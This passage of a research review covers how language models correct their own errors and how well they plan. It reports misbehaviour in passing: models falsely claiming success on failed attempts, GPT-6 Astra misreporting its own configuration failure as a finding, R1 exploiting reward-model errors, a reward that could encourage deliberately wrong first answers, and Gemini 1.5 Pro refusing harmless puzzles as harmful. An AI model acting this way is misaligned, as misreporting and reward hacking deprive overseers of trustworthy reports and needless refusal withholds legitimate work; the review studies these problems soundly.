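In a further experiment, Tsui examined the activations of two models. Activations are the long list of numbers a model uses to represent each token as it reads text. Tsui recorded them at the last token of each error, averaged them separately for errors in the model's turn and in the user's turn, and subtracted one average from the other. The wording was the same in both conditions, so the difference should mainly reflect whose turn the error was in.

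Tsui then put errors in the model's own turn and used this difference to shift its activations towards the pattern for a user's error. A moderate shift raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction left it at 1.9%. Tsui had calculated the difference from GSM8K problems, but using it also raised accuracy on the other two sets, except for Qwen2.5 7B on trivial questions, where the model had little room to improve. This is good evidence that a model's internal record of who is speaking affects whether it corrects an error. But even the strongest shift brought Llama only to 31.4%, less than half of what it scored with the error in the user's turn. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work some other way.

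### Errors that models make naturally

The model would probably not have made most of the errors in these experiments itself, such as answering 3 when asked for 1 + 1. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the source of the errors.

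That is a lower bound on how many of these errors the models had the information to correct, because a model can have that information and still miss an error twice. But the blind spot leaves about nine in ten of the errors unexplained. If it were the main reason for missed mistakes, the models should have caught far more of the errors when they were moved to the user's message.

The large gap between inserted and natural errors probably arises because Tsui scored only the final answer, so a model could succeed by ignoring the faulty solution and solving the problem again. This would usually work on a grade-school problem with an inserted error. But when the error is the model's own, the model has already failed on that problem once and may well fail the same way again.

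### Generous ratings and familiar text

Models also judge finished work, for example when a coding agent decides whether its patch is ready to submit. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. SWE-bench's tests then showed which patches worked.

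Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and random ratings score 0.5.

In an experiment with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated a patch included in the user's message in a fresh context. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The chance of ranking a broken patch above a working one therefore rose from about 1% to 11%, mostly because the model gave broken patches higher ratings. AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the patches came from another model, so the format of the conversation wasn't enough to cause the drop.

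Unlike most of Tsui's errors, these were the models' own. They were also easy to recognise in a fresh context, whereas the small models in Tsui's test missed most errors even when they appeared in the user's message. The two results don't conflict, because the newer models are much more capable and rating a patch is easier than producing the right answer. When a model reviews its own code, starting the review in a fresh context looks like an easy precaution.

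Models also tend to favour their own text over text by people or other models, a bias called self-preference. Khullar and colleagues describe two 2024 studies that help explain it. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and that this ability was linked to self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to low perplexity, where perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. A model's own text usually has low perplexity because the model tends to choose tokens it considers likely.

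Familiarity could explain why a model misses a mistake even in a fresh context. If the model gave a wrong step a high probability while writing, it may also treat that step as normal when it rereads the solution. Other models may do the same if they learned from similar text. But familiarity can't easily explain the results of Khullar and colleagues, because they compared ratings of the same patches in different positions.

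Self-preference persists in more capable models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports tests of six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work.

Poor judgement of quality may explain this better than models' recognition of their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests in which Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. A model that doesn't treat clutter as a fault when it draws a graph probably won't do so when it compares that graph with a better one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the model to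 compare the designer's graph with an equally cluttered graph by someone else.

### Finding the mistake and repairing it

Even a model with no bias towards its own work has to find a mistake before it can fix it. Tyen and colleagues tested these two abilities separately. They measured how well models found mistakes in PaLM 2's solutions, then gave PaLM 2 the correct locations of the mistakes and measured how often it could fix its answers.

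A program deleted the first mistaken step and everything after it, then had PaLM 2 write that step again, with up to eight tries to get a different one. PaLM 2 then continued from the new step to a final answer. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right (fixes) and of right answers that became wrong (breakages).

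| Puzzle | Fixes, true location | Fixes, random location | Breakages, true location | Breakages, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Using the mistake's true location led to 1.7 to 3.5 times as many fixes as using a random one. Tyen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in self-correction was finding mistakes rather than correcting them. Their results only partly support this, because more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every type of puzzle, and about 82% did in arithmetic and closing brackets. PaLM 2 also had only one chance to repair each solution, so it failed if it made another mistake later. A method that explained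 the mistake to the model might have done better.

Knowing where a mistake is doesn't guarantee higher accuracy either. By the formula for fixes and breakages, correction at the rates for tracking objects would raise PaLM 2's accuracy only if it started below about 87%. Tyen and colleagues calculated that a starting accuracy of 50% would rise to 68.6%, but one of 99% would fall to 92.8%. The breakages come from solutions that contain a mistake but still reach the right answer, as in the "hypochlorite" example.

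The researchers also simulated less reliable mistake locations. On most puzzles, fixes began to outweigh breakages once 60% to 70% of the locations were correct, a higher share than GPT-4 achieved. They also tested a smaller version of PaLM 2 on each of the five puzzles after training it on the other four. It found mistakes better than the large version on four of the five, but its best score was 37.7%.

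GPT-4's difficulty in finding these mistakes can't come from leniency towards its own work, since PaLM 2 wrote all of the solutions. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models also had trouble locating errors in students' solutions, even when they could see a correct solution to the same problem. A high score on Self-Correction Bench for errors in the user's message therefore doesn't mean that a model can locate them, because the model can solve the problem again without working out which step was wrong.

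Newer models can still mistake the cause of a problem they have noticed. In Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Asking it to check its results again might not have helped, because the answers really were missing and only its explanation was wrong.

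### Do reasoning models escape these biases?

Tsui found that reasoning models had a small blind spot, and in some cases a negative one. Qwen3 14B gives the clearest comparison because its reasoning mode can be turned on or off. When the errors were in its own turn, its average accuracy was 11.7% without reasoning and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" after the error raised accuracy without reasoning to 86.8%, so most of the difference seems to come from whether the model starts to reconsider. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning examples was an exception, with a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions, compared with 11% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

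Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that reasoning doesn't remove the bias they measured. They varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code, and longer reasoning made it less lenient towards its own work in some cases but not consistently. Greater capability may not help either. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own output and were sometimes more biased.

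The two sides measure different things. Tsui tested whether a model recovers from an error while it is still writing. Reinforcement learning on final answers rewards this recovery, because a model that writes "wait" and changes course is more likely to end with the right answer. Khullar and colleagues tested how a model rates a patch it has already finished, and training that rewards only correct answers does not directly reward it for rating failed work harshly. A reasoning model could therefore be good at correcting itself midway and still rate its finished work too generously.

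Errors that remain in a reasoning model's answer are also likely to be harder to catch, because any checks in its chain of thought have already missed them. Tsui's test with naturally made errors could measure how many of these mistakes a reasoning model would catch in someone else's work, but it covered only three small models, none of which was a reasoning model.

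## Can training teach a model to check itself?

Training can improve a model's self-critique, most reliably on problems whose answers a program can check. Rewarding the model for correcting its own mistakes works better than showing it examples of corrected mistakes, which does little. Reasoning models also learn to check their work when training rewards only the final answer, although most of their progress seems to come from better first attempts.

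### Why imitating corrections is not enough

The obvious method is to collect cases in which a model corrected a wrong answer and train it to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They had the model solve problems from the MATH benchmark, then told it to correct any errors and rewrite its solution. Before training, the rewrite lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%.

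One set of training examples contained the model's own successful corrections. The other paired a wrong solution with a right solution to the same problem, as if the model had revised the first into the second. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to discourage needless changes. The table gives percentages of all problems, and its last row is SCoRe, the researchers' own method.

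| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixes | Breakages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong and right solutions paired | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong and right solutions paired, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
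| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Imitation failed for two reasons. First, the examples contained the original model's errors, but training changes which errors a model makes. As training on paired solutions went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own new ones.

Second, the model can learn to leave its first answer unchanged, as in the fifth row. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt had the same problem. A model can earn full reward on its training problems by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it, so it never has to learn to correct a mistake.

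### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on answers that the model writes during training, so the model always trains on its current mistakes. The first stage rewards only correct second attempts and uses a penalty to keep first attempts close to the original model's. The model can therefore increase its reward only by getting better at revising.

The second stage rewards both attempts, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and adds a bonus to the second:

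bonus = α × (second reward − first reward)

Here α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer adds 2, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2, and a second attempt that is no better or worse than the first adds nothing. In principle, this could train the model to get the first attempt wrong on purpose, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn only 2. That doesn't seem to have happened, since accuracy on the first attempt rose to 60.0%.

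After SCoRe training, the model's second attempt added 4.4 points. The training mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone. The share of problems where it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. By the formula for fixes and breakages, the original model's revisions would have helped only if its first-attempt accuracy had been below about 24%. With SCoRe, that threshold is about 86%.

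Both stages contributed, since revision added 4.4 points with the full method but only 2.2 when the researchers skipped the first stage and 2.6 when they removed the bonus. Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points, which is the difference between its 4.4-point gain and the original model's 11.2-point loss. SCoRe's advantage was 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 test problems, in a more demanding comparison with a model that had the same kind of training on single answers and scored 61.8% on its first attempt.

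The gain was larger in programming. After SCoRe training on one set of short problems, revising its programs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's HumanEval score from 52.4% to 64.6%, while the untrained model improved from 53.7% to 56.7%. In the SCoRe experiments on MATH, majority voting among 32 solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. The training covered only one round of revision, so further rounds may help less.

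### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to check

SCoRe separates a first attempt from a second. During training, R1-Zero, the experimental model described in *DeepSeek-R1*, could check a step, start again or carry straight on, and the reward depended only on the final answer and its format.

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and the training method compared each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right. Ignoring the reward for format, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong answer gets about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

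Every token in an answer gets the same score, which is the score of the whole answer. If a right answer contains a mistake, the word "wait" and a correction, training reinforces all three. Over many questions, mistakes should appear more often in wrong answers and successful corrections more often in right ones, so the model learns to correct itself. But a pointless check in a right answer gets the same score as a useful one, which may be why reasoning models check so much.

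DeepSeek found that ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent during training. Use of "wait" rose suddenly after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at about step 8,200, so longer answers may explain part of the increase.

The paper's best-known example doesn't show a successful correction either. While solving an equation, R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait", mentioned an "aha moment" and started again. Its new solution began with the same step as the old one, squaring both sides.

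### How often does a reflection correct an answer?

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested whether such reflections have any effect. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to mark each possible final answer in these chains, and counted everything after the first one as reflection.

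More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These figures understate how useful reflection is, because most first answers were already right and left nothing to correct. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, its error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%.

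The study's training results are stronger evidence that the first attempt matters most. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's first answers by 7.7 points, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. The researchers also trained two models on reasoning examples, varying from none to all the share that contained a successful correction. The chance that a right answer followed a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend as that share rose.

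A model can also catch mistakes before it reaches its first answer, and this method doesn't count those checks. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted them in *Self-Verification Dilemma* by having GPT-5 classify every step of a model's reasoning. In Qwen3-8B's reasoning, about 85% to 95% of the checks only confirmed an earlier result. The rest could still matter, because a long solution contains many checks. Long and colleagues cut token use by up to 20.3% without losing accuracy by skipping the kinds of checks that had rarely found an error before.

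Both studies found more reflection on easier problems, where there is less to correct. Actual changes of approach may be more common on harder problems. *AhaPro* (2026) reports an average of 0.53 "aha moments" per problem on picture puzzles and 0.32 on the AIME mathematics exam, but only 0.03 on the easier MATH500.

Two other studies found that changing course often goes with wrong answers. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first solution in a chain with later ones. Excluding cases where both were right, the later solutions went from right to wrong in 13.0% to 21.2% of cases, and from wrong to right in 0.9% to 7.1%. This seems to conflict with the small gains Kang and colleagues found, possibly because Jiang and colleagues appear to have judged each later solution, while Kang and colleagues judged the model's final answer.

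d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, analysed over a million chains of thought, most of them from a small Qwen2.5 model during reinforcement learning. That model was right 2.57% of the time when it changed strategy and 16.44% when it didn't. The comparison is misleading, because it includes sliding-block puzzles, on which the model changed strategy most often and almost always failed. In mathematics the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and the difference shrank to about 8 points after the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each problem. Even that needn't mean that changing strategy does harm, since a model may be more likely to change when its solution is already in trouble.

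Asking the same model to reconsider raised its accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. Revision fixed 50,574 wrong answers and broke 23,500 right ones. At those rates, it would stop helping once the model got about half of its first answers right. *REIN* (2026), which combines reflection on a draft answer with the option to abstain, achieved a better balance. Reflection fixed 82 of 747 wrong drafts and broke 22 of 2,454 right ones.

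### Training a model to judge answers

If rewarding correct answers mostly improves first attempts, developers could reward correct judgements instead. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models. One version learned to solve mathematics problems, and the other learned only to judge whether its own solutions were right, from equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The researchers then tested how well the models judged another model's solutions and solved problems from six mathematics benchmarks.

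| Model size | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't make a model better at checking answers. Their results for the two smaller models fit that conclusion, but practice at solving improved the largest model's checking almost as much as practice at judging did.

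More surprisingly, models trained only to judge solutions were about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. The largest model trained to judge also used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues think these models got better at recognising when a solution was probably wrong. Alternatively, judging a solution may often have meant working through the problem again, so the models practised both skills.

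### Rewarding honest grades for proofs

A program can compare a final answer with the correct one, but a proof may reach a true conclusion through invalid steps. DeepSeek found that models trained on final answers often wrote flawed proofs and accepted flawed ones as valid. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model in three steps to find such flaws.

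1. **A verifier for proofs.** Mathematicians gave sample proofs a score of 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score, earning more the closer it came to the experts' score.
2. **A check on the verifier.** The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing its faults. Mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's criticisms, and DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those grades. Its verdict became part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the criticisms, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.
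3. **A generator that grades itself.** When the model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them, it tended to call them correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore trained it to follow each proof with a critique and a score, and rewarded both.

With correct formatting, the generator's reward is:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own grade × quality of its critique

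If the generator gives a grade of 1 to a proof that deserves 0, its reward is 0. If it grades the proof 0 and explains why the proof fails, its reward can be 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate grade and a sound critique gets a reward of 1. The generator therefore gets a higher reward for reporting that a proof fails than for claiming it is correct, and the highest reward for finding and fixing the fault.

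The final model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert graders. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The model both wrote and checked its proofs, which took a great deal of computation. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then wrote 512 revised proofs per round for up to 16 rounds, stopping when one passed all 64 checks. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own work.

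### Does a model admit that it failed?

Most training rewards the answer and gives no credit for admitting failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied what happens to such admissions. Their main task was Countdown, in which a model combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on examples that included reports of failure, then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. They repeated the reinforcement learning 20 times with different random seeds.

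The 20 trained models solved fairly similar shares of the problems, from 34.0% to 49.0%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. The starting model admitted 67.7% of its failures. Half of the trained models admitted a larger share than that, and half a smaller one. Between 9% and 28% of failed attempts ended with a false claim of success, and the other unacknowledged failures ended without comment.

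Tiny differences in training changed the outcome. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues varied only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding. Admission rates ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. In another, they saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times with different random draws. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the final rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

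The instability also affects behaviours unrelated to honesty. The researchers taught models to say "Thanks for the question" without specifying when, and after reinforcement learning the phrase's frequency varied from 0% to 90%. When the models were taught a clear rule for when to use the phrase, 19 of 20 still followed it perfectly at the end. How a behaviour changes during training seems to depend on chance when neither the reward nor the prompt determines it.

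A penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed answers cut the variation between runs by about half. It also lowered the small model's accuracy somewhat, though a 7-billion-parameter model solved slightly more problems with the penalty. The admission rate also varied widely in the 7-billion-parameter model and in a 32-billion-parameter one, but smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models showed no comparable spread.

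A low admission rate doesn't prove that a model failed to notice its mistake. Inserting a message saying that the previous attempt was incorrect did not make admissions more consistent, but inserting the paragraph break that usually came before a report made them more frequent and more consistent. So some models that had not admitted a failure could do so once the text reached the point where a report normally starts.

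### Tasks without a checkable answer

DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a model can be trained to check its own proofs, not only final answers that a program can mark. But DeepSeek could pay experts to grade example proofs, and mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, while there is no comparable standard for judging an essay or a business plan.

For general requests, DeepSeek trained R1 with a reward model that predicts which responses people would prefer. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, which suggests that R1 was learning to exploit errors in the reward model. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. A model trained to critique its own work with this kind of reward could go wrong in the same way, learning to remove whatever lowers its score and leaving other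 mistakes in place.

The habit of reconsidering an answer seems to transfer to new kinds of task more easily than the ability to judge whether the answer is right. Tsui's 5,306 training examples were mostly non-mathematical, yet they helped a model correct errors in mathematical solutions. Finding faults in open-ended work is harder, and *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports systematic failures when models reflected on an open-ended task. SCoRe was tested only on mathematics and programming, and Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their gains are little evidence that training would help with open-ended work.

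## Can language models plan?

The best language models can now solve formally stated planning problems about as well as specialised planning programs. In 2023, GPT-4 failed most problems that involved stacking three to five blocks, and some researchers concluded that language models could not plan at all. Scores rose sharply only with reasoning models.

### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

A model that gives a sensible plan for a dinner party may have planned it, or may have recalled similar plans from its training data. To tell the two apart, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) generates new problems of two types used in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. Its main set has 600 problems of one type, Blocksworld, with at most five blocks and shortest plans of 2 to 16 steps. InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8% of them, and GPT-4, added in a later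 version, solved 34.3%.

GPT-4 also did badly at a simpler task that planning seems to depend on. Given a starting state and a list of legal actions, it described the resulting state correctly 31.8% of the time.

*PlanBench* also includes disguised problems. In Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block from the table becomes "attack", and putting it down becomes "succumb". "Object a craves object b" means that block A is on block B, and "harmony" means that the hand is empty. The prompt gives all the rules in these terms. Another version replaces the names with random strings of letters and digits. A planning program uses only the rules, so it treats the disguised problem exactly like the original.

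Changing the names in a planning test makes recall less useful to a model. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes language models as giant memories whose contents can't be relied on to be true. A blog post in Communications of the ACM compares ordinary planning tests to the interview question of why manhole covers are round, which reveals a candidate's reasoning only if the candidate hasn't practised it. Changing the names gives the model a question it hasn't practised.

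The early results fitted this view. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported scores for ten models without reasoning training. Llama 3.1 405B did best on ordinary Blocksworld, solving 376 of the 600 problems. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 did best with 26, and most models solved fewer than ten.

The disguise could also hurt a model that can plan, because words like "attack" and "feast" have misleading associations. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery problems on the grounds that they were harmful. To test whether the vocabulary was the obstacle, the researchers gave GPT-4 a prompt that included a full translation back into blocks. It still solved only 10%, so the strange words can't explain all of its failures. The prevailing view among these critics, summarized in a 2024 tutorial at the machine-learning conference ICML, is that language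 models can't plan but can help with planning when combined with outside checkers.

### The partial recovery with o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024. Within a week, Valmeekam and colleagues had tested it on the same 600 problems. It solved 97.8% in ordinary Blocksworld, 52.8% in Mystery Blocksworld and 37.3% with random strings. The pattern was similar in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), gives success rates of 94% with the usual names and 52% with disguised ones.

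One of o1-preview's answers to a Mystery problem shows how a model can manage without familiar names, by tracking facts as a plan validator does. For each action, o1-preview listed the facts that had to be true beforehand and the facts the action made true or false. It then used the updated facts to justify the next action.

o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 longer problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. In one published answer, it had to rearrange a tower of blocks ordered A, C, E, F, B, D from bottom to top. It took off D and then B, and as its fourth action placed B on C, although C was still buried under E and F. The remaining 18 actions therefore started from an impossible state.

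The model also often failed to recognise impossible goals. Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 Blocksworld problems with no solution, and it identified 27 as impossible. For 54 it produced a full plan, which was necessarily wrong. In one case it counted A as "on" C because A was on B and B was on C, although the rules defined "on" more narrowly. It also wrongly classified 11.5% of the solvable problems with random strings as impossible.

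At first, reasoning models improved little on these results. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from competitions held between 2000 and 2014. The full version of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking tied for first, each solving 63.4%. They did well on problems about blocks and elevators but poorly on those about a robot bartender and a household robot, which involve more constraints on tools and space. Because the problems were old, the models may have solved some of them by recalling training data.

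### Models against planning programs

Corrêa and colleagues ran a larger test, for which they generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Many were far larger than those in *PlanBench*. The Blocksworld tasks, for example, had up to 477 blocks. In the first results, published in November 2025, GPT-5 did about as well as a standard planning program. A 2026 revision covers newer models.

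Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, with two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plan. Three planning programs, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, attempted the same tasks. Researchers in this field often use LAMA for comparison, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won two tracks at the 2023 competition.

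The researchers then repeated the test with random strings in place of all the names. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three planning programs, has only one column because the names make no difference to it.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
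| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (an elevator carrying passengers) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to goals) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
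| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total out of 360 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

DecStar solved 227 tasks and LAMA 204. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably came from GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one that GPT-5 produced for an elevator problem had 1,729.

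Disguising the names still lowered scores. The number of tasks solved fell by 41% for DeepSeek-R1 and 26% for GPT-5, but only 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model. GPT-4.1 solved no disguised tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning when the names were disguised and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may have caused some of its failures.

### How even was the contest?

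Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, but that lead is too small to show that it is the better planner. Each model tried each task only once, and scores seem to vary by several tasks per domain. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with disguised names than with ordinary ones, though disguising names should not make the tasks easier.

Relative performance also varies widely by domain, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu across Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan repeats much the same actions for each child or nut. It solved 31 fewer across Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. Choosing the best planning program for each domain gives a total of 253 solved tasks, compared with 247 when choosing the best model for each domain.

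Miconic is the most revealing of the domains where models trailed, because all three planning programs solved every task. Finding a valid plan there can't be very hard, because an elevator can collect and deliver the passengers one by one. But plans for large buildings can exceed a thousand steps, and one wrong action makes a plan invalid. The models may therefore fail more because they make mistakes writing out a long plan than because they can't work out what to do.

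The planning programs had far fewer computing resources than the language models. Each program had one processor core, 8 gigabytes of memory and 30 minutes per task, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Better hardware would presumably help the programs, but perhaps not much, because they typically either solved a task within seconds or failed to solve it within the time limit, and the number of possible states grows very quickly with the size of the task.

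Memory could also have helped the models despite the disguise. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their rules alone. It never identified the other four domains, yet it solved seven fewer tasks with disguised names in each group of four. Gemini may have recognised a domain without this being visible, because Google's public interface provides only a summary of the model's reasoning, as Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) point out about their own work with Gemini in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. Even so, a model that recognises Blocksworld still has to work out a plan for a new arrangement of blocks.

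### Valid plans and shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This procedure solves any Blocksworld problem without searching through alternatives, but it can waste many steps. For example, it takes apart a whole tower even when only the top two blocks need to be swapped.

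Finding the shortest plan is harder. Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems for which a formula gives the minimum length. The goal is to stack certain blocks, called goal blocks, into a new tower. Each starts in a different tower, and the one that will form the base already stands on the table. The shortest plan then has this length:

minimum steps = 2 × (blocks lying on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

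Each obstacle takes two steps, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Each goal block after the first also takes two steps, one to pick it up and one to stack it. In one problem, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks lie on block 3 and three on block 16, so the minimum is 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 steps.

Gemini 3 Pro usually failed to find a shortest plan, although the paper's abstract describes it as matching the shortest length with near-perfect precision. In a set of problems with 4 to 220 goal blocks, the model solved about 58% but found a shortest plan for only 21%, roughly a third of those it solved. When each tower held two goal blocks, it solved a similar share but found a shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were about 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

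The planning programs did worse in these experiments. LAMA began to fail at around 25 goal blocks, and a program that guarantees shortest plans solved no problems. But the programs had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the test by Corrêa and colleagues. That team judges that planning programs still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

When it succeeded, Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest possible plan, regardless of that plan's length. Its summaries describe finding a goal block, listing everything above it and removing those blocks in order. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model simulates the task step by step. A model applying a known recipe would be expected to behave the same way, and they acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

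### Results from other models

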